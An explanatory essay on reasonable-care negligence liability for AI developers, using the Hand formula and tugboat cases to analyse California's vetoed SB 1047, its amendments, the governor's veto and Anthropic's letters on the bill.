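# Reasonable-care liability for AI developers: leaving disputed risk judgments to courts

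## What is reasonable care, and who judges it?

Under reasonable-care liability, a person or company that harms someone must pay compensation if it took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its place. This is the ordinary basis of accident law in the United States, covering drivers, shopkeepers and factories, and courts need no new statute to apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence. California's legislature nevertheless passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have written such a duty into statute for developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. A duty of this kind doesn't set a numerical limit on risk or list the precautions required. A court decides afterwards what the defendant should have done, so much of the dispute over AI liability is about how well courts can do that.

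### The elements of negligence

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A defendant who loses pays money but does not go to prison. Trespass and defamation are torts, and so is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually break a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and damage, and the person suing (the plaintiff) must show that the claim is more likely true than not (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

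Suppose a café owner knows the top step at her entrance is loose. She puts off the repair for a month, and a customer falls and breaks his wrist.

Duty is the easiest part to establish, because modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. A café owner plainly owes this duty to the people she invites in. But a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and people generally have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless they have a special relationship with that party or have made the danger worse themselves. That last condition could matter a good deal to an AI developer whose model a criminal has misused.

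Breach means failing to take reasonable care, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, judged case by case. The test is objective, so the café owner can be in breach even if she did her best. Courts hold a newly licensed teenager to the same standard of driving as a professional racer. Choi applies the same test to AI. A hobbyist who builds models would have to know what any reasonably prudent modeller knows, including common techniques. Neither the hobbyist nor the paid expert would have to adopt new research that practitioners do not yet use.

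Causation has two parts. The customer must show that he would not have fallen but for the owner's neglect; if he fainted at the top of the stairs, a sound step would have made no difference. He must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the neglect and the injury is not too remote. If the ambulance that comes for him hits a bus, a court may well decide that the loose step is too distant a cause of the bus passengers' injuries. Choi expects AI developers to contest proximate cause. They may argue that they could not foresee a malicious prompt, although courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. He thinks they would have a better argument if someone else had retrained the model until it behaved quite differently. He gives little weight to the argument that the model is itself an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation. A developer who could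 have foreseen the general kind of harm is not excused because the details were unexpected.

Finally, the plaintiff must show damage. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence. Damage includes bodily injury, broken property, and the medical bills and lost wages that follow from an injury. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate lost profits alone, and they often refuse claims for distress without some physical harm. The damage requirement limits the use of negligence law to control dangerous technology, because a developer who takes an extreme risk but causes no damage owes nothing in negligence.

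### How much care is enough?

Most people would agree that the café owner should have fixed the step. Harder cases require a way to decide how much trouble a person must take to avoid a given level of danger. The best-known attempt to state one is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York.

In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a Hudson River pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges moored outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and the whole group broke loose and drifted downriver. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had been ashore for about twenty-one hours. The tug's side was clearly at fault for the lines,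 and the remaining question was whether the barge's owner had also been careless in leaving it unattended.

Judge Learned Hand answered that the owner's duty depended on three things: how likely the barge was to break away, how much injury would follow if she did, and how burdensome it would be to take adequate precautions. He then put the idea in algebra. If P is the probability, L the loss and B the burden, the owner is liable when

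B < P × L.

This is the Hand formula. Most uses of it need a refinement that Hand did not spell out. A precaution seldom removes a danger altogether, so only the part it removes should count. Omitting a precaution is therefore careless if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the *reduction* in probability multiplied by the loss.

Suppose the owner of the café can repair the loose step for $200. The repair would cut the chance that someone falls and is hurt in the coming year from 2% to 0.5% rather than to zero, since people also trip on sound steps. An injury costs $30,000 on average, so the repair would prevent 0.015 × $30,000 = $450 of expected harm, and she is careless if she doesn't make it. Suppose she could also remove the remaining risk by rebuilding the entrance at street level for $6,000. That would prevent only another $150 of expected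 harm, so she may reasonably decline. The refinement changes the result when the repair costs between $450 and $600. At $500, she would be careless under the crude version, which compares the cost with the full $600 of expected harm, even though the repair would prevent only $450.

Even in the case that gave the formula its name, Hand used the algebra to organise the court's judgment without putting in any numbers. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He then held, narrowly, that the owner ought to have had someone aboard during working hours on a short January day in a busy wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the earlier collision damage, because the men on the tug would have ignored an attendant's protests about the lines.

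### Does it help that everyone else does the same?

A defendant often argues that it did what others in its trade do. Hand (1932) dealt with that defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. A weather station had broadcast warnings by radio, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the broadcasts because their only radios were the masters' private sets, which did not work. Their owner did not supply its tugs with radios, and only one of its competitors did.

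Hand still held the tugs liable. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could warn a crew towing half a mile of heavy barges of dangers they could not learn about any other way. He accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence. But a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, and it cannot set its own test: "Courts must in the end say what is required." Hand acknowledged, however, that there was no settled custom to overrule in this case, because some tugs had radios and some did not.

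Common practice is evidence of what care is reasonable, and often strong evidence, but it does not settle the question. A federal court in Wisconsin still cited Hand's opinion for this principle in 2023, along with an appeals court's remark that even formal industry standards are not conclusive.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force. A plaintiff could point to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which no developer has to follow, and ask why the defendant ignored it. That seems right, but the framework may help a plaintiff less than he hopes because, as Choi notes, it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. A developer that followed such a standard could also cite it as persuasive evidence of care,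 though not as automatic proof.

Medicine and law are the main exceptions, because courts there let the profession set the test. A doctor who follows an established practice is not liable, even if only a minority school accepts it. Choi suggests that this "customary care" standard arguably suits AI better, since methods are changing fast and nobody has settled on a single right way to build a model safely. Experts would still have to testify about what the custom is, and plainly unacceptable practices would still lead to liability. The drawback, which Hand saw in the towing trade, is that a court that looks only to custom has no basis for holding the leading laboratories liable if they all skip a cheap and useful test.

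### Judge, jury and expert

Hand wrote that courts must say what is required, but in an ordinary American negligence trial the judge and jury divide that work. The judge decides questions of law, including whether the defendant owed a duty, what evidence the jury may hear, and how to explain the legal test to them. The jurors, who are ordinary citizens, find the facts, such as whether the step was loose. They also usually decide whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable, such as whether a careful owner would have closed the entrance until the carpenter came. That is a judgment about how people ought to behave, and the legal system deliberately gives it to laypeople. The judge can take the decision from them only if the evidence leaves no room for reasonable disagreement.

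Expert witnesses explain what jurors cannot be expected to know. In a case about an AI model, they might testify about how the developer tested it, what other developers do, and how likely a given failure was. Each side normally hires its own experts. The judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Those who testify have no vote on the verdict, and the jury may believe either side's experts or neither's.

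Not every case has a jury. Both of Hand's cases came from admiralty, the law of shipping, where a judge generally decides without one, and in both he was reviewing a trial judge's decision. His best expert evidence in the radio case was the conduct of the masters who had turned for shelter, rather than testimony from a hired witness. They had judged the weather on the spot, with their own vessels at stake and before anyone knew the outcome, and Hand remarked that courts seldom get evidence so good.

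### Rules, standards and other kinds of liability

Reasonable care is a standard, not a rule. Lawmakers use a rule, such as a speed limit, to fix in advance what people must do, whereas a standard, such as a requirement to drive with care, leaves someone to judge that afterwards. Hand looked through a century of decisions for a rule about absent barge attendants and did not find one. His own court had blamed an attendant who went ashore for breakfast while dockers were handling the lines, and had excused another who left for four and a half hours on business of his own. The answer had varied with the danger in each case. Rules and standards can also work together. If a legislature or agency has set a specific safety rule, such as a traffic law, a court may treat breaking it as careless in itself, which lawyers call negligence *per se*.

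Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite typically has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls, however carefully they laid the charge. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but the court does not have to decide which precautions were worth their cost.

Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. A defect can be a fault in a single item, a flaw in the design of the whole line, or a missing warning. Courts originally meant this liability to be strict, but Choi observes that they now decide most product liability claims by asking what was reasonable, so a design claim can look very much like a negligence claim. He adds that it is still uncertain whether an AI system counts as a "product" when teams of people continually manage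 it behind the scenes.

Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond compensation, to punish or deter. Courts generally require something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A court can award them only if the plaintiff wins on another claim.

Of all these, negligence depends most on an estimate of how likely the harm was. Nobody would dispute the figures for the café step, but experts are far from agreeing on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey,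 about half of the 1,489 respondents put the chance below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or more. Only a tenth of the researchers invited had responded.

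## What did SB 1047 settle, and what did it leave to courts?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, specified which models it covered and which harms developers had to guard against, and gave developers a long list of things to document, test and report. It left courts to decide whether a developer had done enough. The bill contained no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is and set no level of risk above which a developer had to stop, so legislators never had to decide which of those researchers was right.

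### What the legislature fixed

The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, put the 10^26 threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that then existed.

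Starting in 2027, the state's existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the bill's thresholds for computing operations every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train unless the legislature amended it.

Under SB 1047, developers had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight and a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness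 or gross negligence. The California Legislature also included other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity". It did not define how many deaths count as mass casualties.

Before training began, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol and review it every year, removing from the published version only what it reasonably needed to withhold for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality. The state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

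The developer also needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". That covered the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies others had downloaded. The AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and users, objected in an open letter that nobody can switch off an open model once others have it (quoted in Waters, 2024, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*). Earlier drafts could arguably be read as requiring developers to shut down downloaded copies, but the final definition ruled that out.

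Each year from 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor and publish the audit report, again with redactions. It also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. An event could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds) or a model acting on its own, without a user's request, would count if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

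A court could have enforced much of this by checking simple facts, such as whether a developer had published a protocol or filed an incident report on time. But even these provisions left some room for judgment. The cybersecurity protections, for example, had to be "reasonable" and appropriate to the model's risks.

### What the legislature left open

The central duty, in section 22603 of the bill, was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy this duty if they worked. The developer also had to take reasonable care in testing the model, in choosing safeguards before release, and in making sure that people could trace actions back to the model that took them. A catch-all clause required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures", so a developer could not comply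 just by completing the listed steps.

Suppose another round of tests before release would cost a developer $5 million, and the harm in question is $500 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, skipping the tests is careless if they would have reduced the probability of that harm by more than one percentage point. The bill set $500 million as the minimum damage for most kinds of critical harm, but it gave no figure for the reduction in probability, which one competent expert might put at a tenth of a point and another at five points. The bill also did not require courts to use the formula.

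Section 22603 also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban extended to any use beyond training and evaluation, so it would have applied to a model that a company used only internally. An earlier draft required developers to "refrain from" releasing such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced that phrase with a prohibition because it worried that the wording arguably required developers only to try.

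The ban didn't specify whether a court should judge risk by what a careful developer could have known or by what the model could really do. Suppose a developer runs every test that a careful company would run, finds nothing, and releases a model that turns out to be able to help someone make a pathogen. The developer took reasonable care, but the model was dangerous all along. Under the first reading, the ban would add little to the duty of care, while under the second it would come close to strict liability. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which doesn't help much. A court would probably have chosen the first reading, because "unreasonable risk" is ordinary negligence language, but nothing in the text required it to.

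For the duty of care, the California Legislature gave courts more help. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

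All four considerations concern the developer's process. They don't include what a precaution would have cost, how useful the model was, or how likely the harm had been. A court could still have weighed those things, since the four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". But the list would have directed the court's attention to matters with fairly good evidence, such as what a company wrote down and what its rivals were doing.

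"Not conclusive" also means that the bill offered no safe harbour, so even a developer with the best protocol in the industry could lose. The comparison with other developers therefore worked much like custom in Hand's tugboat case. It might also have put pressure on other laboratories whenever one improved its testing, because their protocols would look inferior.

The standard might have become more definite over time. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks by January 2027 and every year after that, and this guidance could include more specific requirements under section 22603. Developers had to consider the guidance but did not have to follow it. They also had to consider industry best practice and the work of bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

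Courts would also have had to decide what it means to "materially enable" a harm. The legislature excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. That test works well if the model gave no help, or if the attack was impossible without it. But the bill did not settle whether a developer was responsible for an attack that took two months with the model and would have taken the attacker two years alone.

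### Who could sue, and for what

Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching section 22603. Employees had a narrower right to ask a court for a temporary order against a developer that silenced them or retaliated against them for reporting a danger.

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. These sums are small next to a critical harm, which could run to $500 million or far more. But the Attorney General could also claim damages, which the bill did not cap, punitive damages under California's general statute on them, and legal costs.

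A developer could owe a penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, even if the harm was much less than a critical harm. If a developer ignored its own protocol and one person was injured as a result, the Attorney General could seek the full 10%. Penalties would go into a state law-enforcement fund, but the bill was less clear about who would receive damages. The June draft provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", while the final text refers only to "monetary damages".

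The California Legislature also tried to stop developers from using contracts or corporate structure to avoid liability. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived the liability or shifted it to users in exchange for access to a model. It would also have required courts, as far as the law allowed, to disregard the boundaries between companies in a corporate group and hold them jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured the group to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. This would have helped plaintiffs when a subsidiary had no assets but its parent did, but not when the whole group was unable to pay a judgment.

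### Judgments before any harm

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a violation that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" even if nobody had yet been hurt, whereas ordinary negligence law requires damage.

The bill also let courts grant injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop. The final text did not require harm or imminent risk for an injunction, but existing law would have limited them. Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He described this bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

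The bill therefore left only some of these judgments until after an accident. In a suit over imminent risk, a court would have had no accident to examine. It would have avoided hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened, but it would have had to deal directly with the experts' disagreement.

SB 1047 also required developers to judge the risks themselves. Within 30 days of first releasing a covered model or putting it to use, and every year while it remained in use, a developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the developer complied with it.

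This second assessment is the closest the California Legislature came to asking for a probability. It didn't require a number, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against giving one, but it would have given a court a dated record of what the company believed before anyone knew the outcome. An officer who called the remaining risk serious would have had to explain the decision to release the model, and one who called it negligible would have needed tests to support the claim. The developer would have had to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests for as long as the model was available to the public or in commercial use, and for five years afterward.

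### Judge or jury?

The final bill does not specify whether a judge or a jury would have decided if a developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators seem to have expected juries when they wrote the June draft. It would have had a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, propose model jury instructions for these cases to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The final bill dropped both the office and the instructions. That alone does not show that legislators had turned against juries, since they removed the office for other reasons.

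Whether a judge or a jury decided a case under SB 1047 would probably have depended on what the Attorney General asked for. American courts traditionally leave injunctions to a judge, while a party to a claim for damages can usually demand a jury. It is less clear who would have decided civil penalties, which punish like a fine but arise in a civil case. In a suit that sought all three, the judge might have decided some issues and the jury others. A single judge would most likely have heard an urgent request to stop a release, where expert disagreement would matter most.

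### How an injured person could have used the bill

In SB 1047, the California Legislature gave injured people no new right to sue over a breach of the bill's safety duties, but it expressly preserved their existing rights. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, including against the developer of a model too small for the bill to cover.

The bill would have made such a claim easier to prove. Plaintiffs in technical cases often struggle to find out what the company did, but here they could have started with the developer's published protocol and audit report. If the developer had skipped a test promised in its protocol, they could have used the protocol as evidence against it. They could also have asked the court to consider the four factors in section 22606(b), although the legislature wrote those for the duty in section 22603 and a court hearing a private claim would not have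 had to adopt them.

A plaintiff might also have argued that a breach of the statute was negligence *per se*. This argument best suits the specific duties, such as having a means of shutting down the model, because they are fairly definite rules. It adds little for the general duty, because proving a breach would require showing a lack of reasonable care, which an ordinary negligence claim already requires. The plaintiff would also have had to show that the breach caused the injury. A missing shutdown mechanism might well cause an injury, but a late incident report usually would not. Since the bill never became law, no court decided whether its provisions could support such a claim.

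The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care and that the bill gave "more clarity than existing tort law". That fairly describes the protocol and the four factors, but it understates the change in enforcement, because under ordinary tort law the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

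"Reasonable care" became SB 1047's general standard only in August 2024, six months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. An early version required a developer to test a model enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability, as the law firm Benesch explained. An amended text on LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking site, shows that legislators replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance".

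Both phrases appeared in the limited duty exemption, which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by determining before training that a model would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June but kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol, which now had to provide such assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

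On 15 August, Wiener amended the bill to replace "assurance" with "care" throughout. This was one of several changes that followed feedback from industry, notably the AI company Anthropic. Calvin said the wording changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He also pointed out that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law.

A developer that has done all the testing it reasonably could may still not know whether its model is safe. It could not then meet a duty to provide assurance. Under a duty to take care, it could point to its conduct, though a court might decide that a careful developer in that position would have waited. The amendment therefore moved the main question from the state of the model to the behaviour of the company, but only partly, because the bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

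The same amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Under the June draft, this office would have reviewed developers' certifications every year, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, accredited auditors and published anonymised safety reports. The June draft would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill moved the start of audits to 2026 but did not require a certificate before release.

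The Government Operations Agency took over three of the Division's tasks: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating audits. A Board of Frontier Models, which the amendments enlarged from five members to nine, had to approve what the agency produced. Developers now had to send their compliance statements directly to the Attorney General. Calvin presented the Division's removal as a response to worries about institutional overhead. But it also left the Attorney General without a specialist office to advise on whether a developer had broken the law, so more of that judgment would depend on the trial and each side's experts.

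Wiener's August amendments also narrowed enforcement. The earlier bill would have let the Attorney General seek civil penalties without showing harm or imminent risk, and a false certification could have amounted to perjury. The amendments removed both provisions and no longer listed deleting a model as a remedy.

### Passage and veto

The bill passed by wide margins, although opposition grew. FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that the Senate approved an earlier version 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

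Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or using sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

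Newsom did not mention reasonable care in his veto message. The nearest phrase is "stringent standards", which he used to criticize the bill's choice of which systems to cover. He also did not object to liability itself or to courts deciding what care was reasonable. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors should be severe and enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the care standard had failed politically, though his silence is not an endorsement of it.

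Newsom's objection about size had some merit, since the agency could not lower the $100 million threshold no matter how dangerous cheaper models became. His objection about context is weaker against the duty of care, because what is reasonable for a model that answers homework questions may be unreasonable for one that runs part of a power grid. It is stronger against the protocols, audits and annual statements, which the bill required for every covered model, whatever its use. After the veto, he convened a working group to design a framework for the largest models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill on the subject.

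## Why leave a disputed probability to courts?

California could have written a maximum level of risk into SB 1047, or had an agency approve each model before release. Either way, officials would have had to decide in advance how dangerous the models were. Under a duty of reasonable care, that judgment can wait until a court hears a case about a particular developer's decision. Supporters of liability have given several reasons, of varying strength, for waiting.

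### Agreement without a number

Suppose one legislator thinks a new model has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and another puts it at one in 100,000. They will probably never agree on what a developer must prove to get a licence. But both can vote for a law against unreasonable risks. The first expects it to make developers pay for many more precautions, and the second expects it to change little about what they do.

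LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, argues that liability in general needs no "ex ante consensus about appropriate risk levels", meaning agreement in advance on how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, it argues, when an agency has to approve products, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, its officials must be able to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard while experts still dispute the estimates.

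However, the two legislators have only passed their disagreement on to a judge or jury. Choi observes that reasonableness works well as a standard where a community shares norms, and less well where opinion is deeply divided. In software, his example, people have long tried to define "reasonable" development, but the field remains split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another.

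A court has an easier question than a legislature because it only has to decide whether one developer should have taken one precaution. Two experts may disagree about how much a round of tests would cut the probability of $500 million in damage, with one expecting a tenth of a percentage point and the other five points. They would disagree about whether to run the tests for $5 million, but both would run them for $50,000, since a cut of just 0.01 percentage points would justify that price. A court could find a developer careless for skipping the $50,000 tests without deciding which expert was right. The dispute matters only for precautions expensive enough that their value depends on whose estimate the court accepts. For an industry that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, those may include many of the important ones, such as delaying a release.

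In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi supports a reasonable-care standard because he can't think of a better practical alternative. He admits that deciding so many cases on what people take "reasonable" to mean seems absurd at first glance, but he doubts that developers would prefer a government checklist, a panel of official experts or strict liability.

### Judging after the event

After an accident, a court can find out what the model did, who was using it and which safeguard failed, whereas legislators have to guess which of many possible disasters to guard against. Anthropic (2024) made a similar argument in a 23 July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than decide how they should prevent ones that were "still hypothetical".

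A court can also see the developer's internal records, because the other side can usually demand them before trial. Anthropic described safety and security protocols as public documents in which each company records what it believes reasonable care requires. A developer that had published one would find it hard to claim that a precaution it had promised to take was unknown in the industry.

However, the facts of an accident show how the harm happened much better than how likely it was. A disaster that had a one in 10,000 chance may look just like one that had a one in ten chance. The court has to work out what a careful developer would have thought before release, and hindsight bias makes that harder. Internal records help most if the developer's own staff had warned that a safeguard was weak, because the court then has an estimate from people who knew the model but not the outcome. If nobody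 at the company had considered the danger, the court again has to rely on experts who disagree.

### When is it cheaper to decide later?

Liability also appeals to people who think that the right precautions will soon change. The best-known economic analysis of the choice between rules and standards, such as reasonable care, is legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes the two only by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. How detailed the law should be is a separate question, since either can be simple or complicated.

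To write a rule, lawmakers pay once, in advance, to work out what the law should require. A standard spares them that expense, but everyone who wants to comply must predict what a court would say, and courts must work out the answer when a dispute arises. A rule therefore usually costs less when the conduct is common and much the same each time. For example, thousands of people drive past the same school every week, so it makes sense to set a speed limit there. If the conduct is rare or varied, lawmakers writing a rule would spend money answering questions that might never come up.

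A simple version of this comparison needs five quantities. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule in advance, n the number of decisions it would guide, and a the extra cost, for each decision, of predicting how a court would apply a standard instead. Let k be the number of lawsuits and c the extra cost of deciding each one under a standard. The rule is cheaper when

F < (n × a) + (k × c).

Suppose a state would have to spend $30 million to work out which safety tests each type of large model needs and write them into a rule. If it relied on a reasonable-care standard instead, developers would spend an extra $1 million on advice for each release, and courts and parties would spend an extra $5 million on each lawsuit. With ten releases and one lawsuit a year, the standard would cost an extra $15 million a year. The rule would therefore save $75 million if it stayed useful for five years,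 but only $15 million if it was out of date after one. With these invented figures, the rule saves more than it costs only if it lasts more than two years.

Anthropic gave an example of how quickly such rules might become outdated. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, yet they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company called such policies "wet clay" and warned that the legislature and state agencies might be wrong about which measures worked. In a second letter a month later, Anthropic (2024) added that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, as in aerospace, and that this might take as little as two to three years. On that estimate, this argument for waiting could have begun to weaken as early as August 2026.

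The small number of developers also favours a standard, because the cost of writing a rule would be spread over few decisions and large companies can afford good legal advice. But the formula includes only the cost of making, predicting and applying the law. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law if its content is fixed before they act. If a developer misjudges what a court would require and a catastrophe follows, the harm could be far greater than what the state saved by not writing a rule. Courts can make a standard more predictable by deciding cases, but they may get few chances because catastrophes are rare.

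### Who knows the model best?

A developer knows how it trained its model, what its tests found and what another month of testing would cost, and legislators have to ask it for this information. Anthropic argued that deterrence makes use of developers' "specialized knowledge", because a company that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to act on what it knows without waiting for the state to find out and tell it what to do.

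The law professor Gabriel Weil relies on a similar argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied that liability deals directly with the central problem. In his view, developers impose risks on other people and will take too many unless they have to pay for the harm.

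But Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, and the argument from knowledge seems to favour that. Weil's *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), a commentary on an earlier draft of the bill, warns that developers will ask which boxes they must tick to stop the Attorney General from proving a violation, when he would rather they asked what would make their systems safe. He adds that a violation would be extremely hard to prove if nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy.

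Under reasonable care, a developer's private knowledge affects its liability mainly if the other side can uncover it. That could give a company a reason not to look for problems, since a test it never runs can't produce damaging evidence. SB 1047 partly addressed this by directing courts to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk, so a cursory investigation would count against it.

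The argument also assumes that developers know, or can find out, how to make their models safer at a sensible cost. Choi questions this assumption in the case of strict liability. If developers don't know how, liability is only a deterrent penalty and brings no hidden knowledge into use. Weil accepts that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems (the most capable models), but he thinks making developers bear the risk is the best way to get them to find out. Whether he is right depends on how much safety research responds to money. Reasonable-care liability gives developers less incentive to find out, because it doesn't require them to use techniques that nobody has invented.

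### Anthropic's two letters

In July, Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 unless the legislature adopted its amendments. Under its proposal, developers would have had to publish a protocol but could have decided what it contained. Before any harm, the state could have acted only if a company failed to produce, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and a protocol that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the developer would have shared liability even if someone else had misused the model.

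Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, and it contrasted a model with a laptop to explain why. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can, at least in principle, train a model not to help.

By 21 August the legislature had adopted many of these amendments and rejected others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original bill and the company's requests. Anthropic now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It listed as one benefit a clearer standard of care, which would connect a developer's liability for foreseeable misuse to the quality of its protocol. It still worried that the Attorney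 General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to check compliance with duties as general as "reasonable care".

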